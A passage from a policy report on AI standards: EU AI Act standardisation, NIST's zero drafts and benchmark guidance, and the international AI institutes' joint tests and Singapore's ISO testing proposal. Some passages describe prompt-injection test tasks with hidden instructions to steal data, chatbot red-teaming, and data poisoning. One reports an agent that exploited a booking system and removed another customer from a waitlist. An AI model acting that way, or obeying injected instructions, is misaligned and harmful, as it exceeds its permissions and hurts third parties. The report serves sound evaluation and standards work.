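The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have made this worse. The duties would have started some months after the Commission decided that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. That gives companies more certainty, and a committee can't gain extra months by working slowly unless the legislators postpone the dates again.

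### Common specifications: the unused threat

The Commission does have a fallback. Under Article 41 of the Act as adopted in 2024, it can write "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It may do so if it has requested a standard and one of these things has happened:

- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
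- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- the standards do not comply with the request

A further condition is that the Official Journal does not reference a suitable harmonised standard and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable period. A provider that does not follow the common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good, so the specifications are harder to ignore than a standard.

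In theory, this is the kind of threat the FSB lacked with the accounting boards. CEN and CENELEC would lose control of the text, and the companies in their committees would lose their say in it. The missed April 2025 deadline also seemed to meet one of the conditions.

The threat was weak in practice. A standards body that already has drafts can nearly always argue that a standard will arrive within a reasonable period. The Commission would also need people to write the specifications. A dozen officials were enough to review the drafts in February 2025, but writing rules on bias, robustness and cybersecurity from scratch is a much bigger job, and many of the experts who could help already sit in JTC 21. The value judgements would be no easier for Commission officials, although they at least answer to elected politicians.

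The October 2025 measures are the best evidence that the threat had some effect, since CEN and CENELEC broke with their normal procedure when the Commission could have claimed that they had failed. But they had reason to hurry anyway, because the duties were due to apply in ten months. As the deadline approached, the Commission proposed more time instead of its own rules. CEN and CENELEC can reasonably infer that it would rather have a late standard from them than write one itself.

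A threat to impose its own specifications might work better if the Commission prepared to carry it out. With its next request, it could publish draft specifications for one or two subjects and set a date when they will take effect if no standard has arrived. The committee could also use the drafts as a starting text. The Commission would lose some goodwill, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that open interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards as a whole. That risk is real, but postponing the law for 16 months is unlikely to help the standards' reputation either.

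### How ISO texts enter the European set

Agreements with ISO and IEC let CEN and CENELEC adopt international standards, with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that ISO and IEC's subcommittee SC 42 had published or was developing in late 2025. About 20 of them overlapped with JTC 21's programme and were marked as contributing to harmonised standards. Where JTC 21 does not adopt an international standard, it can write its own text, as it did for quality management.

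Adopting an ISO standard is usually much quicker. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 5259-4, which covers how organisations ensure the quality of data for machine learning, in July 2024. European national bodies considered it between 31 January and 3 April 2025, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025), and CEN approved it on 18 May, ten months after publication.

At a press conference on 24 November 2026, Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that China had led the work on this standard and that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance (Fu, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa went further and reported that the European Union itself had adopted the standard.

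The European documents support only a modest version of this. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text without modification, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). All 34 countries represented in the two organisations, seven of them outside the EU, then had to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones by November 2025. That was a success for the people who drafted it, though it was 18 months old at the time of the press conference.

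The foreword to ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not mention a Commission request, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard (EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). It can't have been a harmonised standard under the AI Act before mid-October 2026, because EN 18286 was the first. Experts in JTC 21 may have drawn on it for their own drafts. A company that follows it may find it useful when preparing its case under Article 10, but does not gain a presumption that its data comply with the Act.

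The word "adoption" in the Chinese statement is ambiguous. It can mean that a European standards body published the text, which is what happened, but the audience could easily have understood that EU regulators had endorsed it. When Europe is said to have adopted an AI standard, it is worth checking the Official Journal for a reference before drawing conclusions about the law.

Adopting international texts has another drawback for the Commission. Groups representing consumers, workers and small firms have a right to join European committees, but they need the approval of national members to join ISO and IEC ones. Hennessy and Mügge note that some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison status to the European trade union confederation and to a body representing small businesses. If CEN then adopts the international text unchanged, those groups can comment only after most of the decisions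 have been made.

### No request for general-purpose models

Neither the 2023 request nor its replacement covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable of these, called models with systemic risk, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The Commission has not asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for these evaluations.

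The Act requires the Commission to issue requests covering these duties "as applicable". Without such a request, the Commission can't adopt common specifications for them under Article 41 either, because that power depends on having first requested a standard.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on the most powerful models, including the duties to address risks from cyberattacks and from loss of control, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported. The EU went ahead with these rules although nobody had started on the standards for them, whereas it postponed its rules for hiring software because the standards were late.

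The Commission could do this because it had a substitute, the code of practice for general-purpose models that it published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from developers and others, and developers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. It took about a year to write, much less than EN 18286, and no national body had to vote for it. If the Commission later requests a standard on evaluating these models, on its own initiative or at the urging of a proposed taskforce on evaluation standards, JTC 21 could start from a text that developers already use, as the ISSB did with the climate recommendations.

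## NIST's drafts for AI standards committees

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, is trying a process in which it writes the first text of an AI standard itself. It calls this text a zero draft and plans to give it to a committee that can change or reject it. The European Commission instead asked a committee to write AI standards and waited for the texts.

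NIST announced the project in March 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had released one complete draft, on documenting AI models and datasets, and an outline of another, on testing. It had submitted neither to a standards body.

### A coordinator in a private system

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, explains how. The act also directs NIST to coordinate the government's standards work with the private sector. NIST describes itself as the "federal AI standards coordinator", which means finding out where standards are missing and which projects matter most to agencies and companies.

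INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector, represents the United States in SC 42. NIST is one of many participants, so it does not control what the country proposes to ISO and IEC. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) contrasts this arrangement with top-down systems abroad, where a government may direct others to develop particular standards and so has more leverage to use them for geopolitical influence.

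### What NIST considered ready in 2024

NIST wrote the plan because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required one. The plan sorted subjects by how much the world needed a standard, how urgent that need was, what international involvement would add and how advanced the science was.

| NIST's assessment | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | terminology; testing methods and metrics; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data; incident response |
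| Needs more science or groundwork | energy use; conformity assessment; datasets for testing |
| Needs significant foundational work | explaining a model's outputs; how people and AI work together; hardware performance |

NIST called a subject "ready" if at least one part of it was ready. In the case of testing, NIST thought committees could start on general methods, such as how to show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and on tests for bias. It thought they might need more research before starting on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to misuse it, or on which tests work best for safety risks. Most of what a standard for finding dangerous capabilities would cover was therefore outside the part that NIST considered ready.

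SC 42 had done little on measurement by then. NIST counted three measurement projects among the subcommittee's 28 published documents and four among the 33 in progress. None of the seven measured the effects of deployed systems on society.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but NIST kept the plan's priorities. In March it offered four subjects for zero drafts, all from the "ready" group: documentation, testing, terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

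The research behind a testing standard has moved more slowly. The plan cited a forthcoming document, NIST AI 200-2, as part of the groundwork, but NIST did not release a draft until 7 August 2026, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using a general-purpose test.

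### From topic to submission

People who use AI standards had repeatedly told NIST that they wanted them quickly, and that the drafting needed a wider range of experts than standards committees usually attract. It is difficult to do both at once, because more participants usually means more argument. NIST's answer is to collect the wider input before the formal process begins. NIST sets out the method on its project page:

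1. NIST proposes topics and asks which to choose and what each draft should cover. It took up documentation and testing from the four it had offered.
2. It publishes an outline and gathers input. According to Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, this comes by email, from listening sessions that other organisations host, from a working group of federal agencies, and from NIST's AI consortium.
3. It writes a full draft.
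4. It takes comments and revises the draft, more than once if necessary.
5. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.
6. The standards body decides whether to start a project, and if it does, its members can rewrite the text.

Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explain in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that their draft will go to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it, the usual procedure applies. NIST expects to contribute heavily but to be "just one voice among many", and it does not expect to maintain its own version.

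The drafts follow ISO and IEC's wording conventions to make the transfer easy. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Because a government agency's "shall" could look like regulation, the foreword explains that the requirements bind only those who claim to follow the document. A company can ignore the templates, but if it says that its model documentation conforms, it has to meet their requirements.

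### Two drafts, and what they leave out

| | Documentation | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed outline | 12 September 2025 | 29 July 2025 |
| Comments on outline due | 17 October 2025 | 12 September 2025 |
| Full draft | July 2026 | none by 30 July 2026 |
| Comments on full draft due | 16 September 2026 | |
| Intended recipient | INCITS/AI, then SC 42 | a standards body |
| Submitted by 30 July 2026 | no | no |

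The documentation draft offers one template for datasets and one for models, and advises organisations on how to fill them in and keep them up to date. Industries can add their own fields through "profiles". Published evaluation results are easier to compare when developers describe their models in the same way. But Amironesei and Dunietz warn that details of evaluation results can help malicious users as well as customers.

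NIST originally considered covering whole AI systems, but by September 2025 it was proposing to cover only datasets and models, according to its *Extended Outline* (2025). CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an American advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems. The July 2026 draft still leaves systems out because NIST considers the practices for documenting them less mature.

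The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which matters for safety. If a company runs a chatbot with a separate filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, the model template does not cover the filter, although the chatbot may behave very differently without it. NIST told reviewers that it had found no principled way to include some components of this kind and exclude others, and asked for suggestions.

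NIST narrowed the testing draft even more. In March 2025 it offered "methods and metrics" for testing as the topic, according to ANSI (2025). By July 2026 it was planning a general framework of concepts, objectives and constraints that would not focus on specific methods. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) describes the aim as helping practitioners tailor tests to particular systems.

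NIST says it adjusted both topics to minimise overlap with existing standards projects, which is sensible. But two laboratories could follow the same framework, test the same model differently and reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. The G20's request about loan losses had the same weakness.

Neither draft was close to becoming a standard in late 2026. NIST said its next revision of the documentation draft might be the final one. Even if NIST had finished that revision on the day comments closed and INCITS/AI had forwarded it immediately, a 12-week ballot in SC 42 would have run until 9 December. The testing draft was less advanced, because NIST had not published a full text a year after the outline.

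### The consortium's six groups

On 29 May 2026 NIST reorganised the group of outside organisations that advises it on AI measurement. More than 280 had joined, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, nonprofits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk (2026). The AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups. As NIST described them, they work on:

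- the zero draft on testing
- tools for assessing AI risks, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA
- gaps and open questions in evaluation science
- the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, such as leaking sensitive information
- documentation templates for datasets, models, systems and tests
- chemical and biological security, a subject that an earlier task group had covered

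A dedicated group may help with the testing draft, which needs people who have run such tests. The documentation group covers whole systems, so it could also write some of the material missing from the documentation draft.

The consortium invites "technically capable" organisations, which have to sign a research agreement with NIST. A group that represents people harmed by AI but employs no engineers might struggle to qualify. It can still comment on the public drafts, but members can contribute while NIST is writing them.

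### Guidance on benchmarks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of NIST, writes about evaluation, but not for a standards committee. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. In these tests, a model attempts a fixed set of tasks and software scores the results. They are easy to repeat, which makes them useful to organisations short of time or experts.

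NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators. It has three parts:

- deciding what the evaluation is for and choosing benchmarks
- setting up and running the tests
- analysing and reporting the results

NIST presents AI 800-2 as standalone voluntary guidance. Its announcement does not name a standards body to receive the document, and the zero-drafts project does not include it. Comments on zero drafts become part of the public record, whereas CAISI did not plan to publish comments on AI 800-2, though the public might still obtain them.

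NIST can revise standalone guidance when testing methods change, without another round of ballots, and others can use it immediately. The international network of government AI institutes already refers readers to AI 800-2 in its own guidance, NAAIMES (2026). A committee could still take over guidance that is already in use and turn it into a standard later, as happened with the climate task force's recommendations.

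The draft drew comments from groups that don't usually take part in standards work. Civil rights groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and asked NIST to expand it, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Researchers submitted findings on the reliability of AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

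Automated scoring has limits as a way to test agents. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is right can miss a serious mistake along the way, so an evaluator has to look at every step.

In November the centre moved on to a harder kind of test, which measures uplift, or how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something. These tests usually compare people who have the system with people who do not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on the subject and is open for comments until 22 February. In 2024 NIST had listed measuring effects on people in realistic settings among the subjects that might need more work before anyone could standardise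 them.

### Work on AI agents

The American work on agents is at an earlier stage. CAISI asked the public for information about the security of agents, and The Box Commons replied on 6 March, according to its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). In May, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. One difficulty they discussed was that disconnecting a single computer may not stop an agent, because it can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

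The workshop report, published in November, lists NIST's plans to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents and add guidance on incidents that involve agents. A separate document will offer voluntary principles for cases where a highly capable agent goes beyond its assigned task during training or evaluation. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports plans for another consortium task group on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them.

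These plans are for NIST guidance rather than zero drafts. That is probably right for now. NIST left whole AI systems out of its documentation draft because practices were not mature enough, and agents are among the most complicated systems. But companies that already sell agents will settle on their own ways of testing them, and a later standard may have to accommodate those.

### Is it better to draft first?

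NIST hopes that its drafts will help committees agree faster. No committee has received one yet, so there is no direct evidence that they do. Preparing the drafts has not been quick. NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to publishing a full draft on documentation, nearly as long as the company identifier standard took from start to finish.

A good draft could still save the working group time, though it would not shorten the ballots. ISO's adoption process would be quicker, but the documentation draft's foreword is written for an ordinary new project.

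The case on technical quality is stronger. An academic or a small charity can email NIST without joining a national committee or paying for travel. The drafters also learn about objections before countries start to negotiate. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), submitted on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised NIST's method as thoughtful and inclusive.

China and other countries with votes in SC 42 have reason to suspect that NIST's drafts serve American interests. The 2024 plan said that standards should not favour particular nations if they are to be widely used. Two years later, the consortium's tasks include promoting American AI technology. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in international work on evaluation partly to "reflect American values, and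 counter authoritarian influence". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) called NIST's drafting essential to American leadership in AI. None of this makes a documentation template biased.

American policy can also change while a standard is in progress. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If the order applies to the final documentation draft, NIST will have to use a term that clashes with the ISO and IEC vocabulary it has taken care to follow, though SC 42 could easily change the word back.

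Losing staff or independence would do more harm. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A different group at NIST writes the zero drafts, but its work depends on the same government's continued interest and on some of the same expertise.

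Giving up NIST's control of the drafts protects them to some extent, because no American president can order a text withdrawn or reworded once SC 42 has accepted the project. The committee might still lose the NIST experts who know the text best. Reassuringly, the four topics survived the change of president in 2025, even though the executive order behind them was revoked.

NIST's lack of votes is a more immediate problem. It must first persuade INCITS/AI, where companies may disagree with it, and the United States then has only one vote in SC 42. Even if the United States supplies an expert, at least four other countries must vote yes and supply one too. The comments that individuals and organisations submit to NIST's open consultations do not commit any national body to vote yes or pay for an expert. Before submitting a draft, NIST should find four other countries willing to help write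 it, because their experts would then have a reason to stay with the project.

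## The network of AI institutes and Singapore's testing proposal

Since November 2024, ten public bodies that work on AI safety and evaluation have been trying to agree on how to test AI models. They have run three joint tests, and they published their first guidance in July 2026. They do not appear to have a liaison with SC 42 or to have submitted anything to it.

Their work reached the committee anyway through Singapore, one of the countries involved. Singapore's national body proposed a document on testing generative AI and cited the joint tests as practice to follow. SC 42 accepted the project, and a working group was still drafting the text in mid-2026.

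### Ten members and a new name

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Commission. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and builds on a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

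By February 2026 the members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network had "re-focused" on the science behind evaluation. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American institute had also dropped from its name in June 2025.

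The UK coordinates the network in 2026 and leads the writing of its guidance, but it can't order the other institutes to follow that guidance. Members can also stay out of joint projects. The United States, which hosted the network's launch, is not among the nine participants listed for the 2025 test of AI agents.

The network has even less power over standards bodies than the FSB does. No standards body belongs or reports to it, so a committee could ignore its advice without having to answer to anyone.

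### Three joint tests

Before a standards committee can choose a method for evaluating AI, someone has to test whether different laboratories using it get the same result from the same model. The network has run small experiments of this kind.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, covering school mathematics, answering questions from a given passage, and general knowledge in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy to be informative about a strong model. The network wanted to learn how to run one test in several places. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that the exercise showed that minor differences in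 method can affect the results.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a larger exercise on languages, presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and used them to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, list the difficulties: grading was partly subjective, translations were imperfect, and automatic grading had limits.

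In July 2025 the network published its exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, split evenly between the two risks and mostly adapted from public datasets. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages and gave them to two unnamed models with simulated tools so that a failure could not hurt anybody.

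The tasks came in three forms. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, which the agent had to ignore while still doing its job. The remaining tasks were harmless but risky if done carelessly. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

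Human evaluators marked each attempt, and two other models judged the same attempts. Seah and colleagues calculated two figures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as a pass ÷ all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which a person and the judge model disagreed ÷ tasks that the person could mark

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap only weakly suggests that models are less safe when taking actions than in conversation.

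An agent could also fail without doing harm. It failed if it refused a harmless request, and on the careless-handling tasks it could fail because it did not manage to use its tools. The score therefore mixes safety with competence. UK AISI concluded that evaluators need to record more than pass or fail.

The judge models' verdicts differed from people's on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and in most languages the models were more lenient. Suppose people pass 40 out of 100 agent attempts, and a judge model's verdict differs on 23. If all 23 are wrong passes, the judge's pass rate is 63%. If 12 are wrong passes and 11 are wrong fails, its pass rate is 41%, close to the human rate even though nearly a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. A standard that allowed automatic judges would therefore have to require checks of individual verdicts as well as the total.

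The British institute led the other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models the same tasks and allowed ten attempts at each. They then varied one setting at a time. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, reduced the accuracy of one model and barely affected the other. Letting each model process 5 million tokens of text per attempt instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes.

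These results make it hard to write one set of test conditions into a standard. A fixed temperature could disadvantage one model, so UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. The two models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Evaluators who looked only at the scores could have attributed some of those failures to a lack of ability.

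The network rightly presented the exercise as a study of method. Testing two models per strand can reveal a problem with a procedure but can't establish that a better procedure works for most models. The cybersecurity team listed the narrow choice of models and low statistical power among its limitations.

### What the institutes agreed

In December 2025 the American institute hosted the network in San Diego. Two months later the members published a preliminary consensus of eight points and five open questions.

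The eight points are mostly about how to conduct evaluations well. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe the method well enough for others to repeat it, check the quality of the results and state how uncertain they are. They should report each evaluation separately, put the main findings in language that policymakers can follow, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. The members did not agree on any particular test.

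They could not settle three harder questions: how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it, how much detail to publish when the same detail could help a criminal, and how closely reports should follow a fixed template. The last question matters for a standard because a shared template is one of the easier things for a committee to write.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of this consensus into guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which it completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and score most answers by computer. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on the same subject, and adopts that draft's three design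 principles: comparable results, realistic conditions and reasonable cost. The United States had only one vote in SC 42, but it supplied the starting text for the network's guidance.

An evaluator who follows the guidance goes through these steps:

1. Define the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose benchmarks that measure it, and check that they are neither too easy nor likely to have appeared in the model's training data.
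3. Adjust prompts and settings so that the model shows what it can do.
4. Start with small runs, then do the full test and keep complete logs.
5. Look for faults, including cases where the model cheated or seemed to know that it was being tested.

If an evaluator tries 20 prompts in the third step and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The network therefore recommends tuning the prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. It suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with four, tune on 146 and keep 50 for the final score.

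But 50 questions give an imprecise answer. If a model gets 60% of them right, and each question is an independent sample of the skill, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07, or seven percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more. That is reasonable in guidance, but an auditor applying a standard would need to know how many questions are enough.

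The guidance leaves out much of what safety testing involves:

- red-teaming
- tests of agents, although much of the advice applies to them
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, and assessments that need experts in a field

It also excludes building new evaluations and interpreting the results. Two evaluators could follow every step, get the same score on a test of hacking ability and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

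The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. It plans to agree on further practices, especially for agents. Individual members have also begun to answer the open questions, including Singapore on testing whole systems and Canada on what to disclose. France advises evaluators with little money to ask first which results would change a decision.

### The missing link with SC 42

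The July guidance does not mention any ISO or SC 42 project. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions standards bodies once, as one of the groups the institutes will need to coordinate with. The network has not announced a request to SC 42 like the one IMO made to ISO about armed guards, or said that it will offer the committee its text.

The network would probably not qualify for category A liaison, because it looks more like an agreement between government offices than a legal entity. Category C is more realistic and would let the network's experts take part in one working group. But SC 42's members would have to approve the application, and most of them are from countries outside the network.

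The members can also act separately through their national bodies, without any liaison. If all nine countries in the network were P-members of SC 42 and voted together, they would supply almost half of the 20 yes votes in the earlier example. Five of them would also be enough to fill the quota of five experts. Filling the quota may matter more than the votes, because few people have run these tests and several of them already work for the institutes.

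So far only Singapore has clearly used its national body in this way.

### Singapore's proposal

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has spent several years building tools for testing AI. They include AI Verify, a testing toolkit; Moonshot, a language-model evaluation program that Singapore used in the agent exercise; and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies try out tests on AI applications. In January 2026 IMDA published its Starter Kit, which sets out five main risks in applications built on language models, the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results.

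IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presents ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the next step in that work. The announcement came on 20 April, the first day of an SC 42 plenary in Singapore, where more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected. Ler's *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42119-8 as a new proposal.

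SC 42 had already taken up the work. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates its start to 12 September 2025. A Technical Specification (the "TS" in the title) needs the same opening vote as a full standard, so Singapore must have had its two-thirds majority and its five experts in place about seven months before the plenary. IMDA was still finishing the Starter Kit when the project began, so the kit and the proposal developed at the same time.

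The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, gives SC 42 several reasons to act. According to the text, methods for assessing generative AI are fragmented and industry increasingly wants common ones. Existing ISO documents on testing apply to any kind of AI and give little help with a chatbot, whose possible answers are almost unlimited.

In its proposal, Singapore argued that AI safety institutes usually combine red-teaming with benchmarks, and cited the network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 as evidence. It also named the software the institutes had used, Moonshot and the UK's Inspect. The tests helped to justify a new project, although the network itself had no right to propose one.

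A joint working group of SC 42 and the committee for software engineering is writing the document. In June 2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, which marks a new project in the work programme, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. DIN still showed it as an approved work item in July. Neither ISO nor Singapore appears to have announced a later stage. If the 36-month limit runs from the date DIN gives, SC 42 has until September 2028 to bring the text to its final approval stage.

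The work may go slowly because SC 42 already has many related projects. Singapore mentions more than a dozen other ISO documents in its proposal, including Part 7 of the same series, which is about red-teaming. Drafters have to establish what each document already covers before adding anything. Singapore also promises to coordinate with a separate working group on language processing to avoid contradictions.

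Hosting the plenary gave Singapore a chance to win support for the text. Around the meeting, it arranged training with ANSI for other Southeast Asian countries, and ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe these events as building expertise and don't mention votes. The events may help with both, since a national body that understands the subject is less likely to abstain and more likely to find an expert.

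### Two texts with different gaps

| | Network guidance | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | published July 2026 | working group draft by June 2026 |
| Who decides the text | ten institutes | members of SC 42 |
| Subject of the test | mainly models | systems that take text and produce text |
| Benchmarks | yes | yes |
| Red-teaming | no | yes, using prompts |
| Agents | no | not mentioned |
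| Interpreting results | no | yes |
| Numbers | a few rules of thumb | no detailed quantities |

The SC 42 document would fill two large gaps in the network's guidance, on red-teaming and on interpreting results. Its red-teaming guidance covers only attacks made through prompts, such as persuading a chatbot to ignore its rules. Testers would need other guidance for attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data.

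Singapore proposed a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that would not set, for example, a minimum number of prompts. This should make it easier for countries to agree, but it also weakens the promise that results will be comparable. Suppose that one in every 100 attacks of a certain type gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The chance that a tester finds none of these failures in *n* independent attempts is

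0.99ⁿ

If a system fails on 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, while one who makes 500 has less than a 1% chance. Both could use the same well-documented method, yet the first would probably report no failures. A specification that sets no minimum number of attempts should at least require testers to state how many they made and how large a failure rate they could have missed.

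The more urgent gap is in testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another customer from the waiting list. A test of the agent's text output would not detect this.

IMDA responded to such incidents with a separate Starter Kit for agents on 14 October 2026. Testers check whether the agent got the right result, which tools and information it used, and whether it kept to its permissions. Government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI contributed to the kit. Singapore was publishing advice on agents while SC 42 was still working on its proposal about text.

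### Fort's three models

Before the network began, Kristina Fort compared three arrangements through which AI safety institutes might contribute to international standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compared how quickly each arrangement could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much technical expertise it could draw on.

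| Arrangement | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | high | low | high | safety thresholds for advanced models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | medium | medium | high | plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | low | high | low | shared methods for interpretability |

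In the Seoul arrangement, institutes from like-minded countries would write standards for themselves and might later submit them to SC 42. Fort hoped for an "AISI effect", in which other countries would copy these standards, especially if they became binding in the institutes' own countries. In the global arrangement, institutes would play a smaller role, advising their national standards bodies and perhaps providing experts. The ratings are Fort's own judgement, but they are specific enough to compare with what happened next.

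The network closely resembles the Seoul arrangement, with the same members except that Kenya joined and Germany and Italy do not have separate seats. The institutes completed three joint tests in about nine months, which fits Fort's high rating for responsiveness. Their guidance came more slowly, 20 months after the launch, although the members wrote it within about seven months of the San Diego meeting. It covered only the most established kind of evaluation.

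The network also has real expertise, but it is small and loses a lot when one member stays away. The American institute took part in the pilot and hosted the San Diego meeting, but it missed the exercise on agents, where practice was least settled. NIST has said the US institute will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members may have similar aims, which a shared technical background doesn't remove.

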